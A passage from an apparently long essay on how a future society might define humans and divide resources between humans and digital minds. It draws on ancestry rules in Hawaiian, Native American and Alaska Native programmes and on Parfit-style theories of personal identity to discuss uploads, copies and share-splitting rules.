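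The proportional rule removes the reason to make small adjustments around a threshold. Pakistan's 2008 reform let wage earners choose a tax schedule in which a higher rate applied only to income above the threshold. Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant clusters at the new thresholds, even though the rates above them were very high. But someone who can go from 100% to 0.1% biological by plugging in a machine gains almost as much under the proportional rule as under a threshold. A better measure of how biological someone is would do more to prevent this than a smoother formula.

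### Several people in one mind

Suppose five friends connect their brains so closely that thoughts pass between them as easily as between the two halves of one brain. They might become one person. IEET's *Can we upload our minds?* discusses the claim that two brains sharing exactly the same stream of thought are a single person, but its author doubts that anyone could know whether this is true. Officials would still have to decide whether the friends get five shares of the resources or one.

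If the friends can disconnect and go back to separate lives, all five should keep their shares. Sharing some experience doesn't turn two people into one. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains and reportedly share some sensations, yet they are plainly two people.

If the friends can never separate, four of their five shares could lapse, or the new mind could own all five. Letting four lapse would leave one share to support five bodies. It would also break a promise to at least some of the friends, unless joining had killed them. The friends could easily avoid the rule by each keeping a few private thoughts. If the shares came from a common pool, the neighbours would gain from the four that lapsed, so they would have a reason to declare that close couples with linked implants were really one person.

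Pooling avoids these problems and is fairly safe for everyone else, because joining creates no new claimants. Lawmakers would have to decide when each share ends. If a human share normally ends at death, the joined mind could lose one whenever one of its original brains died, even though the mind lived on. Votes would be a bigger difficulty, because a single mind casting a million of them might decide an election, though one casting five rarely would.

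### An AI with a piece of a human

An AI could also absorb a small piece of a human. Suppose Iris, the AI in a grown body, connects its computer to one gram of living brain tissue. If the tissue was grown in a dish, it should bring no share, because nobody was promised one. If it came from a woman who is still alive, she keeps her share and Iris gains nothing. If it is all that remains of a woman who has died, her share should normally lapse, because she hasn't survived in any sense that would matter to her, even if Iris can recall a few of her childhood memories.

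A threshold rule handles this case well, because one gram of tissue would leave Iris far below any reasonable limit. The proportional rule could be disastrous. If 800 trillion digital minds each attached enough living tissue to count as 0.1% human, together they would have as large a claim as 800 billion humans. If eight billion humans shared a common pool with them, each human's income would fall by 99%.

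A minimum fraction would stop this, but it would bring back a threshold that people could stop at or cross. It would be better to allow a fraction of a human share only for someone who had once held a whole one. Samir would qualify, but Iris would not. Officials would need a record of who had held a whole share to apply this rule.

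## Defining humans by ancestry or by a list of names

Officials could also use records to decide who is human, without examining anyone's body or brain. They could apply an ancestry test, which checks whether a claimant descends from humans, or look for the claimant's name in a closed register, which lists everyone alive on a chosen date.

### Descent in the right way

An ancestry test counts a being as human if it descends from humans in the right way. Most disputes would be about what "the right way" means, because every digital mind that people create descends from them in some sense. Moravec, whose earlier book was titled *Mind Children*, thought people could see intelligent machines either as humanity's "worthy successor" or as humanity itself in a new form. If any origin in human minds were enough, all digital minds would count as human, and none would be left on the digital side of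 the split.

Lawmakers could accept only some kinds of descent. Each row of this table accepts more than the one above it.

| Descent that counts | Omar (gene-edited) | Ruth (upload) | Ruth's digital child | Iris (designed AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth to human parents | Passes | Unclear | Fails | Fails |
| Also a copy of one human's mind | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Also a combination of such copies | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
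| Any origin in human minds | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Ruth's result in the first row depends on whether the upload is still Ruth, who had human parents, or a new being without human parents. Hull's view that species are lineages supports this row, because copying is not biological reproduction.

The third row becomes harder to apply if some of the child's mind is new. Suppose Ruth and another upload each supply a third of their child's mind, and engineers design the remaining third to give the child a perfect memory. Lawmakers could require a minimum human fraction, and this child would be two-thirds human.

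But suppose the engineers who built Iris trained it on the writings of a billion people. Nearly everything in Iris's mind would come from humans, although no single person would have supplied more than a tiny part. Iris could claim a higher human fraction than Ruth's child. Lawmakers could reply that learning from people's writings is not descent, but they would then have trouble accepting Dearnaley's proposal, which treats an AI trained on enough data about one person as that person's upload.

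Ancestry could also become hard to trace. Moravec expected ex-humans and former robot companies to trade designs, skills and "entire personalities", until nobody could easily tell which had started out human.

### Equal minds with different parents

Suppose Iris and Ruth's child function in the same way and have the same experiences. By the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, they have equal moral status, yet under the third row one receives a human share and the other receives nothing. A defender could reply that origin often affects what people own without affecting their moral status. For example, two babies have equal moral status even if only one will inherit a farm.

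This is a good argument for letting Ruth leave her own share to her child, but a much weaker one for giving the child a new share. The baby inherits a farm the family already owned and can't demand another from the neighbours. If Ruth made a million children, they could divide her share without taking anything from anyone else.

Bostrom and Shulman mention two philosophers' theories that might make a being's relationships or origin relevant to moral status itself. Mary Ann Warren holds that pets and babies have a higher status than their abilities alone would give them, because of their relationships with others. Shelly Kagan holds that a human with a severe cognitive disability has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that created this person could easily have created someone with typical abilities. Neither theory gives much reason to rank Iris below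 Ruth's child, because both raise the status of beings with limited abilities, and Iris can reason as well as the child can.

### Half Hawaiian

Several programmes in the United States already distribute land or services by descent. They serve peoples who lost land to settlers and governments, and the tribal nations among them are political communities with their own governments. These programmes show what happens to ancestry rules over several generations, but not whether reserving resources for humans is fair, because digital minds have taken nothing from humanity.

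In 1921 Congress passed the Hawaiian Homes Commission Act, which set aside about 200,000 acres for people with at least 50% Hawaiian ancestry. They can lease land for 99 years at $1 a year, and about 29,000 people are waiting for a lease, according to ABC News' *A lawsuit challenges Hawaii homestead leases limited to those with 50% Hawaiian blood* (2026). Robin Puanani Danner, an adviser to an association of homesteaders, said that plantation owners had wanted to include only full-blooded Hawaiians because they expected that one day none would be left. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Kahele Introduces Bill Lowering Blood Quantum For Home Lands* (2022) describes the 50% rule as a compromise with the sugar industry that was far stricter than Hawaii's delegation wanted.

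Digital minds could bargain in the same way, agreeing to a generous human reservation if its ancestry rule meant that hardly anyone would qualify in a few centuries. The humans' negotiators would need to examine the membership rule as carefully as the percentage.

Proving ancestry takes a lot of work. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2021) reported that a handful of staff check hundreds of applications a year against family trees and official records, looking for birth certificates that list an ancestor as fully Hawaiian. Ruth's child could have better records if her computer logged exactly which parts came from whom. But officials might not be able to tell where the parts came from by examining the child's mind alone, so they would have to trust whoever kept the log.

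The 50% rule soon became a problem for families who already held land. If a leaseholder with 50% Hawaiian ancestry has children with someone who has none, the children have only 25%. In 1982 Hawaii lowered the minimum for a leaseholder's spouse and children to inherit, and Congress consented in 1986, according to the Department of the Interior's *HHCA Amendments*. Spouses and children now need one-quarter Hawaiian ancestry. Native News Online's *A Proposed Federal Law Could Lower the Barrier* describes a leaseholder named Sterling whose children all qualify, but most, or perhaps all, of Sterling's grandchildren do not. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Successors to lessees*, if no relative qualifies, the land returns to the programme and the state pays the family for the buildings and crops, minus any debts.

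Hawaii voted in 2017 to lower the minimum for these relatives to one thirty-second. Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 80* (2017) argued that the old rule displaced families, and that leaseholders would look after their homes better if they expected their descendants to keep them. The change needs the consent of Congress, which has not given it. If a leaseholder with 50% Hawaiian ancestry and all their descendants married people with none, the change would let four generations of descendants inherit instead of one.

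People who want a new lease still need 50% Hawaiian ancestry. David Kalahiki, who is one-quarter Hawaiian, moved into an apartment on Kauaʻi after his house burned down in 2024. The state then bought the building for people with 50% ancestry and told him to leave, as Grube reports in *This Hawaiian Man Became The Face Of An Anti-Homelands Campaign* (2026). If his wife had held a homestead lease, he could have inherited it with one-quarter ancestry.

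Kalahiki and a neighbour are suing with help from the Pacific Legal Foundation. The foundation filed another case in June 2026 to open the leases to people of any ancestry. Danner replies that Hawaiians are more than a race, because they have a political relationship with the federal government. Defenders of an ancestry test for humans would need a similar answer, and would have to show that the test protects a community or fulfils a promise.

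### Fewer members every generation

*Tribal Membership Requirements and the Demography of "Old" and "New" Native Americans* (Thornton, 1996) cites a 1986 projection by the US Office of Technology Assessment. Within a century, the proportion of American Indians with half or more Indian ancestry would fall to 8%, and the proportion with less than a quarter would rise to about 60%. The main reason was intermarriage, since almost 60% of American Indians were married to non-Indians.

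For comparison, a 1950 survey of Indians living on reservations (tribal lands) found that about 87% had half or more Indian ancestry and under 4% had less than a quarter, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Indian Health Care* (1986). Comparing against this survey overstates the expected decline, because people on reservations were less likely to marry non-Indians than people in cities.

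The projection didn't mean there would be fewer American Indians. Their numbers had grown almost continuously since 1900 and passed 1.9 million in 1990, partly because more people had begun to identify as Indian. But a tribe that required half Indian ancestry could lose members while the number of its members' descendants grew.

The Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes in Montana responded by tightening their rules, and from 1960 admitted only newborns with at least one-quarter ancestry. Other tribes lowered their minimum or dropped it. Of the 302 tribes for which Thornton had information, 21 set the minimum above a quarter, 183 set it at a quarter or less, and 98 required only documented descent from a member.

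In the 1980s, officials proposed requiring a minimum degree of Indian ancestry for federal medical care from the Indian Health Service. According to NCUIH, a national council for urban Indian health, tribes protested and Congress blocked the change. A study released in 1996 concluded that the change would have had catastrophic effects on Indian and Alaska Native communities.

The same arithmetic applies to the descendants of uploads. The next table starts with a fully human ancestor and shows the last generation that would qualify. In one column, half of each new person's ancestry comes from outside the group, as happens when every descendant marries an outsider. In the other, engineers design a third of every new mind, and the rest comes from parents of the same generation.

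| Minimum human ancestry | Half from outside each time | One-third designed each time |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 1st generation | 1st generation |
| One-quarter | 2nd generation | 3rd generation |
| One thirty-second | 5th generation | 8th generation |
| None | No limit | No limit |

Five human generations take more than a century, which gives a legislature time to change the rule. Digital minds might produce eight generations in a week. At that rate, a minimum fraction would exclude most of Ruth's descendants almost immediately, while having no minimum could let them outnumber everyone else in the human reservation. Changing the fraction would do little to avoid either result.

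### Who decides who belongs

Thornton reports that US courts let tribes decide their own membership unless Congress has legislated otherwise, and quotes the legal scholar Felix Cohen, who called membership "a political relation rather than a racial attribute".

The best-known case is *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, had married a Navajo man. The pueblo admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did, so her children could not become members, even though they had grown up there. The US Supreme Court held that she could not sue the pueblo over the rule in federal court, and the rule remained in place.

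The argument for leaving such decisions to the pueblo is that a small nation can't govern itself if a much larger one chooses its members. A human minority surrounded by trillions of digital minds could make the same argument. But a court that stayed out completely would leave people like the Martinez children without protection. It would also let the members of a common pool vote to exclude others and divide their shares among themselves. A better arrangement might let humans decide whether to admit newcomers, but have an outside court stop them from expelling anyone who was promised a share in the original split.

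### The Alaskans born too late

A closed register fixes the number of shares, and Alaska has had one for more than half a century. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act, which became law on 18 December 1971, gave Alaska Natives nearly $1 billion and more than 44 million acres to settle their land claims, according to a document in the Reagan Library. Congress put the money and land into corporations owned by Alaska Natives. Every Alaska Native then alive could enrol for 100 shares in one of 12 regional corporations, and village residents could receive another 100 in one of more than 200 village corporations, according to a Government of Canada paper.

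Officials still needed a definition to draw up the list. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1602. Definitions*, a "Native" was a US citizen with at least one-quarter Alaska Native ancestry. But once someone enrolled, their shares didn't depend on whom they married or how they lived.

People born after that date received no shares of their own, though they could inherit some. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 100-241* (1988) let existing shareholders decide whether to give them shares. Shareholders might be reluctant, because new shares dilute old ones.

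Many of the voters were parents or grandparents of those left out. Yet *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021) reports that only about a dozen of the roughly 200 corporations had issued the new shares by December 2021. It also describes a man named Gatten, in the Arctic town of Utqiaġvik, who had inherited ten shares from his mother but still couldn't join a programme that offered land for homes. This suggests that people who own a pool may be slow to admit newcomers, even their own children. Ruth's digital children, whom most voters would never have met, could expect less sympathy.

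The cutoff also affected some people born before it. Sealaska's *An Update for Ineligible Descendants* explains that Sealaska, one of the regional corporations, can't issue stock to anyone born before the cutoff with less than one-quarter Native ancestry unless Congress changes the law. These people can get stock only by gift or inheritance. But the corporations can admit descendants of Natives born after the cutoff. Someone born in 1970 with one-eighth Native ancestry could therefore be ineligible for new stock that a brother born after the cutoff could receive.

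### A list of everyone alive

Suppose a society registers everyone alive on 1 January 2027 and gives each of them one share of the human reservation. This list settles several of the earlier cases. Ruth keeps her share after she uploads, provided the upload counts as the same person. Samir keeps his no matter how much of his brain he replaces. If Omar is on the list, he can enhance himself as much as he likes without affecting his share. Iris can't get on the list by acquiring a human body.

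A register made now would hardly need a definition of a human, because nobody has been uploaded and today's brain implants leave no real doubt about who is human. The longer a society waited, the more it would have to argue about whom to list. It would also have to find people without birth certificates, many of whom are poor, and decide whether to list patients whose brains had been preserved but not yet scanned.

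The dead would receive nothing, although Bostrom and Shulman think past generations should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. A society could set aside a fund for them. Without one, the retired teacher's upload could have a share if she died the day after the list was made, but not if she died the day before.

An exact date would also influence when people had children. If a share were worth a fortune, announcing the date two years ahead would cause a baby boom. A government could avoid this by choosing a date that had already passed.

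The register is much less useful for deciding how to treat people born later. The society could let shares lapse at death, let people inherit them, or issue new ones.

If shares lapsed at death, the reservation would gradually pass to people who didn't die. Unless biological lifespans increased, nearly everyone with a human share after about 120 years would be an upload. A fund meant to protect humans would then support digital minds, and biological people born after the cutoff would have no share.

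Inheritance would keep the number of shares constant. Ruth could leave hers to one biological grandson or a million digital children without changing her neighbours' shares. But large families would become poorer, as Gatten's ten shares suggest, and people who lived indefinitely might never leave their children anything. Shares could also end up with minds that had no human ancestors. U.S. Congress' *P.L. 92–203* (1971), as later amended, removes the votes from some Alaska shares when they pass to someone who is neither a Native nor a Native's descendant, and restores the votes if the shares return to a Native or a Native's descendant. A similar rule could let Ruth leave her income to Iris while keeping control of the reservation with people on the register and their descendants.

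New people could also receive shares if each share was small enough. Suppose humans received 10% of the accessible universe and each registered person received a quadrillionth of the whole. The reservation would hold 100 trillion shares, of which the first eight billion people would use 0.008%. At 100 million births a year, the rest would last about a million years. Digital children could use up the shares in 14 doublings of the population.

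The society could therefore issue a new share for each biological birth, while digital children would inherit from their parents. This would bring back a biological test, but officials would apply it only once, at birth, so no one could lose a share by changing later. Digital children might object that they are just as much their parents' children, but the earlier example of the baby reactor supports limiting new shares for anyone who can multiply that fast.

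### Belonging to a community

A society might prefer to count someone as human if they take part in human life. Thornton notes that many Alaska Native villages define membership by a "common bond of living together", and that any resident may be a member. This works in places with a few hundred residents because they know who lives there.

Larger programmes have used a similar test. In the 1980s, the Indian Health Service required no minimum degree of Indian ancestry and treated people of Indian descent whom their local community regarded as Indian. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, officials could consider evidence such as tribal membership, where a person lived and whether they took an active part in tribal affairs. Officials estimated that nearly a million people would be eligible in 1986, so a community test can work for a large population if local groups judge who belongs.

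Ruth would do well under such a test because she still telephones her sister and argues with her neighbours, and they would probably vouch for her. A recluse might do badly, even though his body and history are ordinary. People should not have to be sociable to keep a pension, so the test could only supplement another rule.

It would also admit many AIs, as Shulman and Bostrom warn. If Iris ran a hospital's schedules for 20 years, hundreds of nurses might vouch for it. A personal assistant that talked to ten million customers would have more social ties than any human ever has, and its makers could design it to be easy to love.

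Lawmakers could instead ask whether the neighbours regard the claimant as human. The nurses might be fond of Iris and still say no. But communities would disagree about whether an upload is human, so Ruth could lose her share by moving to another town.

A community test makes more sense for deciding who may live in a territory. Residents of a town can reasonably care whether a newcomer will take part in community life, and a digital mind refused there could live somewhere else. The residents could welcome Iris as a neighbour without giving it a human share, because Iris would already have income from the digital allocation.

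## Defining humans by psychological continuity, and counting copies

Ruth's neighbours vouch for her based more on her memories and her way of arguing than on her body or family tree. Officials could use the same standard and count a claimant as human if its mind continues the mind of someone who was human. Ruth would then keep the share that a biological test would take away. But every copy she made would also continue her mind, so lawmakers would need a rule for counting copies.

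### The links that hold a life together

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), explained psychological continuity in terms of direct connections between a person at one time and a person at another. An earlier essay (Parfit 1973) listed the main kinds. A memory connects a person to the experience she remembers, an intention connects her to the later act that carries it out, and a lasting trait such as stubbornness connects the occasions on which she shows it.

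"Connectedness" means that these direct connections hold, and it comes in degrees. At 80, Ruth has many connections to herself at 79 and only a few to herself at eight. Parfit calls connectedness strong if the number of connections that hold over a day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life. "Continuity" is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

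A chain of psychological connections can link two stages of a person's life that have no direct connection. Suppose Ruth at 80 remembers being 45, and at 45 she remembered her tenth birthday, which she has since forgotten. She still has continuity of memory with the ten-year-old. The University of Kentucky lecture notes *PHI 350 Parfit* call continuity transitive and connectedness intransitive. Parfit concluded that a person's identity over time is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and that "in its nature it has degrees".

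Continuity suits officials better than connectedness, because nearly every ordinary adult has it. But it can't define "human" by itself. A newborn has no earlier mind to continue, and a man with late dementia may have lost so many psychological connections that he is no longer continuous with his earlier self, yet both are plainly human. The test can therefore only carry forward a claim to a share that began another way, such as by birth, and living people would have to keep their shares even if they failed it.

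### Does Ruth survive the scan?

Parfit's relation holds "with any cause" (Steuwer 2020, *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*), so a scanner can preserve it as well as a living brain can. On this account, Ruth's upload has everything that mattered in her ordinary survival from one year to the next.

The main rival account is animalism, which holds that each of us is fundamentally a biological organism. The philosopher Eric Olson defends it in *To be human is to be animal*. Animalists point out that a living animal with a working brain is sitting in Ruth's chair, and that it presumably thinks. If Ruth is a separate thing that also thinks, there are two thinkers in the chair, when there seems to be only one.

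In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson describes the hope that people could escape disease and ageing by ceasing to be biological. If animalism is right, nobody can do this, because an organism that stops being biological stops existing. Ruth would then have died in the scanner, and the upload would be a new person.

But animalism gives a strange answer about transplants. Suppose surgeons moved the thinking part of Ruth's brain into another body and left behind a breathing body with no thoughts. Most people would say that Ruth went with her thoughts, but animalism implies that she stayed behind, because the animal did. Brenner (2024) raises broader doubts about uploading that don't depend on animalism. He finds problems with the ideas that uploaded people would be souls, computers, patterns or simulated objects, and he doubts that copying someone's mental states could move that person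 into a computer, whatever people are.

In PhilPapers' 2020 survey, *Survey Results*, most of the 1,016 philosophers who answered the question doubted that someone survives if a digital emulation replaces their brain.

| Question | Answer | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading (1,016 answers) | Survival | 27.46% |
| | Death | 54.23% |
| | Other | 18.80% |
| Personal identity (1,615 answers) | Psychological view | 43.65% |
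| | Biological view | 19.07% |
| | Further-fact view | 14.86% |
| | Other | 31.58% |

The totals exceed 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer. The "further-fact view" holds that identity depends on something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul. Far more philosophers accepted a psychological view than thought uploading was survival, so some who hold a psychological view probably doubt that an emulation would have a mind, or think that continuity needs a living brain. More philosophers accepted survival when a teletransporter rebuilds a person from new matter (35.24%) than when a person is uploaded.

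A law that gave Ruth a share because she had survived would thus rest on a minority view. But wrongly refusing her would be worse than wrongly giving her the share, because it would deny a living woman what she was promised, rather than waste one share on a mind very like hers. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she survived should still give her the share if wrongly refusing would be more than twice as bad as wasting it.

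The answer may also depend partly on what the officials do. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan 2015) describes David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West's theory that a community's practices help determine what counts as surviving. These practices include whether people expect to have the later person's experiences and whether property passes to that person. On this theory, people would survive teletransportation in a society that treated it as travel, but not in one that treated it as death. If this is right, letting Ruth keep her share is part of what would make her the same person, so officials can't first find out whether she survived and then decide about the share.

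### Changing a little at a time

Suppose Ruth survived, and now edits herself. Each month she replaces a random 2% of her memories, habits and aims. The chain never comes close to breaking, because she keeps 98% from each month to the next. After three years, about half of the woman who entered the scanner remains, and after 19 years, about 1%. Under Parfit's threshold, Ruth could even replace 49% of herself every day and still be continuous with the woman in the hospital, though only about a thousandth of that woman would remain after ten days.

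By then Ruth might think and feel exactly as Iris does. A continuity test would give Ruth a human share and Iris none, although nobody who talked to them could tell them apart.

People who never upload also change slowly. Briggs and Nolan discuss an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined Methuselah living for 969 years and changing at an ordinary human rate. His memories, ambitions and personality change completely over 137 years. At that rate, a biological woman of 300 would share none of these with herself at 150, yet few people would stop her pension for that reason. Lawmakers who wanted to disqualify Ruth for drifting would have to disqualify long-lived biological people too, or explain why the speed of change matters.

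They could use connectedness instead, since the Kentucky notes report that Parfit thought it might matter more than continuity. A person's share could shrink as the original connections were lost, so that Ruth would receive 1% of a share after 19 years. But this rule would reward people for not changing. To protect his income, a grieving widower might rehearse old memories and refuse treatment that would change him. Officials would also have to count connections, and nobody knows how many memories should count as much as one character trait.

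Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds could guard against harmful changes by saving earlier states of themselves, which would review later changes and approve or veto them. This could also limit drift. Ruth as she was in the hospital could be woken every ten years to say whether she still recognised her successor. Officials would have to wake the same saved state each time, because if each state were checked only by the one before it, the changes could add up to as much drift as a chain of memories allows. But the saved Ruth would know nothing that her successor had learned in the meantime, and while she was awake there would be two claimants to one share.

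### Imitations and the dead

A claimant might also never have been the person it resembles. For example, Dearnaley would accept an upload that is a model trained on data about one person. If engineers first trained the model on people in general, it would fill any gap in that data with what similar people usually do.

The gaps would be very large. Suppose a woman spoke 15,000 words a day for 60 years, about 330 million in all, and left three million words of letters and messages. The engineers would have less than 1% as many words as she spoke, and no direct record of the thoughts she never expressed. Her relatives might still enjoy an afternoon with the model, because they would mostly ask about things she had told them.

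Parfit's phrase "any cause" makes these imitations hard to exclude. The woman went to a wedding and described it in her diary, the model learned from the diary, and now it seems to remember the wedding. Her experience therefore caused the apparent memory, by way of the diary. Lawmakers could require a more normal cause, but a brain scan isn't a normal cause of memory either. It would be better to ask how many of the person's psychological connections are preserved. A good scan would preserve most of them, including ones nobody had recorded, whereas a diary preserves a few.

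Officials could check for this if people prepared in advance. Ruth could deposit sealed answers to a hundred questions about things she had never written down or told anyone, such as what she was afraid of at school. An accurate upload should know most of the answers, while an imitation would have to guess. The check would fail if someone stole the answers, and it would be unfair to people with poor memories. It also couldn't help with anyone who had died before the scheme began.

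The dead matter to this split because Bostrom and Shulman suggest that replicas might benefit them. Perhaps 110 billion people have lived and died. If each got one replica with a full share of a common pool, the number of claimants would rise from eight billion to 118 billion, and each living person's share would fall to about a fifteenth of its previous size.

Suppose instead that the dead received the 1% of humanity's allocation mentioned earlier. Each replica would have about 1/1,400 of a living person's share, which would pay for about a tenth of a human standard of living at the 120-to-1 digital prices used earlier. The fund could afford replicas of some of the dead, but not all at once.

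Nearly all of the dead left too little evidence for an accurate reconstruction. No diary or photograph survives of a typical farmer from the year 900, so engineers would have to invent almost everything about him. The resulting mind might be happy and likeable, but it is hard to say how its happiness would benefit the farmer. It would be a new digital mind and should draw on the digital allocation. Carrying out what is known of the dead farmers' wishes, for instance by looking after their graves or their descendants, would take fewer resources and might do more for them.

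### One person with two successors

Even a perfect upload raises a problem that no imitation does. Suppose technicians start two programs from Ruth's scan, one in Lisbon and one in Nairobi. Both remember her pupils and want to call her sister, and each is as psychologically continuous with her as a single upload would have been. But they are two people, since one can learn Portuguese while the other doesn't, so they can't both be identical to Ruth.

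If officials give a share only to someone identical to Ruth, neither program gets one, although either would have received it if the other had never started. It seems absurd that Ruth would survive if one program started but die if both did. Parfit argued that in such a case Ruth's relation to each successor contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and that since this relation isn't identity, identity can't be what matters.

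Lewis wanted to keep identity, so he held that two people were present all along and shared one body until the scan, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. On a branching view, there was only one Ruth, and she lives on in both branches. Goldwater (2021) reaches a similar view in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*. He argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies.

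These theories suggest different ways of counting. If Ruth is like a book, she is one person however many copies exist, and one share is enough. If Lewis is right, two people need an income, and there were already two before the scan. Parfit's account doesn't give a number. Shulman and Bostrom also leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original.

A resource split can avoid choosing between these theories, because the number of people and the number of shares need not match. The original promise went to one woman, who expected one income. Both successors can inherit her one claim, just as two heirs can inherit one house.

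### Eighty-eight billion claims

If every copy drew a full share, a few people could take most of a common pool. Suppose 1% of eight billion people each make 1,000 copies. The 80 million copiers add 80 billion claimants, so claims rise from eight billion to 88 billion and each share falls to one eleventh. In general, if a fraction *f* of the population make *k* copies each, every share falls to

1/(1 + *fk*)

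of its former size, which here is 1/(1 + 0.01 × 1,000), or 1/11.

Each copier's group now has 1,001 shares, worth 91 of the old ones. The 99% who made no copies used to hold 99% of the pool and now hold 9%. Those people can only catch up by copying themselves. If everyone made 1,000 copies, each group's shares would again be worth one old share, which would have to support 1,001 people.

The smaller share would also hurt the copiers much less than their biological neighbours. At digital prices, an eleventh of a share still buys a copy almost 11 times as much life as a full share used to buy a human. A biological neighbour has to buy food and housing with the same amount, which would be $2,727 a year if the old share was worth $30,000. Under policy C, by the simple model used earlier, each person would lose only about one of 36 units of good.

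If the same 80 billion copies instead joined 80 trillion digital minds already sharing the digital allocation, each mind's share would fall by only about 0.1%. A copy can therefore receive an income from the digital allocation without receiving a human share.

### Gaining weight by dividing

A thought experiment that circulated online shows how few resources such an attack could take. A villain learns that his rivals will soon switch on an AI that will shape the future according to what all humans want, with equal weight for each. He can't build a competing AI in time, but he can upload himself. He wants a trillion copies but has room to store only a few hundred. He gives each copy a slightly different experience so that it counts as an individual, then stores them all in one archive, which is possible because nearly identical files compress so well together. The other eight billion people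 would then have less than 1% of the weight.

The villain gets his trillion votes by paying only to store his copies, which never need to run, so making copies expensive to run would not stop him. Lawmakers could refuse to count minds that aren't running and weight the others by how much experience they have. Stored copies would then give him no votes, but the rule would favour anyone who could afford more or faster hardware. Lawmakers could instead make similar minds share a single weight. Ordinary people who happened to agree would then lose influence to people with unusual views, unless the law could distinguish a copy from someone who merely thought alike.

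A closed register, which counts only people who were alive on some earlier date, would stop the villain completely, because he would have one entry however many files he made.

Briggs and Nolan found that on some assumptions a person could count for more even before dividing. In their example, six people are about to share a pie. A sixth of the pie gives someone 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. Sharing it equally looks best, but next week doctors will divide one of the six into 100 people, and she asks for the whole pie.

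Her argument uses Lewis's theory, which implies that if 100 people will exist after the operation, 100 people already share her body and will all enjoy whatever she eats. Equal slices would give 32 units to each of 105 people, or 3,360 in total. Giving her the whole pie would give 63 units to each of the 100 and nothing to the other five, or 6,300 in total. Someone who counts people this way and wants to maximise the total therefore has to give her the whole pie. The enjoyment is over before the operation begins, so the argument does not depend on what the 100 will need later.

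In a resource split, a man of 30 who plans to make 1,000 copies of himself at 60 could use the same argument to claim 1,001 shares now. He could collect those shares for 30 years and then decide not to make the copies.

Lewis's method of counting seems to block this. He counted people who share all their parts at a given time as one person at that time, so there are six people at the table. Briggs and Nolan object that a moral theory should be about making the world better across all times, and we can't work out how to do that from a count at one moment. This is a fair objection to the method as moral theory, but officials who pay an annual income only need to know how many claimants there are that year. Counting this way would give the man one share until he was 60, but it wouldn't prevent his copies from claiming 1,001 shares afterwards.

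Briggs and Nolan think it is more promising to add up the welfare of "person-stages", short stretches of a person's life, than the welfare of whole people. The woman at the table then has one present stage, so her pie counts once. Counting stages also avoids a worse result for Methuselah. If any two stages within 137 years of each other belong to one person, infinitely many overlapping people are present on his 300th birthday. If we add up the welfare of whole people, a small treat for him could then outweigh years of misery for anyone with an ordinary lifespan.

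But adding up stages ignores the order in which things happen. A life that starts in poverty and ends in contentment has the same total as that life in reverse, yet many people think the first life is better. Copies that run after the division would also still add stages, and therefore weight.

### Rules for dividing one share

Under a one-share rule, a person and all their copies get one share of the human reservation between them, but Dearnaley leaves open how they should divide it. Suppose Ruth's share is worth $30,000 a year and she makes 1,000 copies. If a copy can live as well as a human for 1/120 of the cost, it needs $250 a year.

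| Rule | Each copy's yearly income | Effect on neighbours' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy draws a full share (and 1% of people do as Ruth does) | $2,727 | Fall to $2,727 |
| Copies and original split one share equally | $30 | None |
| Original assigns the share | Anything from nothing to $30,000 | None |
| Maker funds each copy in advance | $250 or more | None |

Splitting one share equally among an upload and its copies is simple, and it works well when there are few copies. One share could support an uploaded Ruth and 119 copies at a human standard of living. With 1,000 copies, each would have only 12% of what it needed for that standard.

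Lawmakers would also have to decide how to divide a share when copies make copies. Suppose Ruth has two successors who hold half a share each, and the one in Lisbon makes 98 more. If all 100 minds then split the share equally, the Nairobi successor's portion falls from a half to a hundredth through no choice of her own. This would restart, among Ruth's successors, the copying race that a common pool causes. Inheritance law solves this by dividing by branch instead of by head. The Nairobi successor would keep her half, and the 99 minds in the Lisbon branch would divide the other.

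Letting the original divide the share would be more flexible. Ruth could give more to a copy who wanted to live in an expensive robot body and less to one who was content with a small virtual house. But she might keep everything for herself and leave the copies with nothing. The law could reduce this risk by making her choose the portions before the copying and then assigning them by lot. Since Ruth would remember making the choice whichever one she turned out to be, she would have a selfish reason to be fair.

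A rule that the maker must fund each copy resembles the bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for parents who could produce babies at will. At 2% interest, a permanent income of $250 costs $12,500, so Ruth would need $12.5 million before she could make 1,000 copies. The rule guarantees each copy a living, but it also lets rich people make more copies than poor people, which would be alarming if copies could vote.

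Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that duplicates share their creator's vote removes this danger. The 1,001 minds could each cast 1/1,001 of a vote, or they could decide by majority among themselves how to cast one shared vote. Fractions seem fairer, because under majority rule 501 of the minds could control the whole vote and leave the other 500 with no influence.

The fractions would become harder to defend over time. After 50 years, the copies might have different friends, religions and politics. Identical twins also come from a single embryo, and each gets a full vote, but nobody can produce a million twins to influence an election. A society could therefore let a copy earn full standing if making and raising it was about as slow, costly and unpredictable as raising a child. Few copies would qualify at first, because a new copy is an adult who will almost certainly vote as its maker does.

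Equal splitting also handles theft badly. Bostrom and Shulman warn that criminals could copy digital minds against their will, and that pirating such software can amount to kidnapping. If a thief stole Ruth's file and ran 1,000 copies, an automatic split would cut her income to $30. The funding rule would instead make the thief pay for the copies. If the police never caught him, the public would have to support them, as it supports abandoned children.

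### Copies who did not choose to exist

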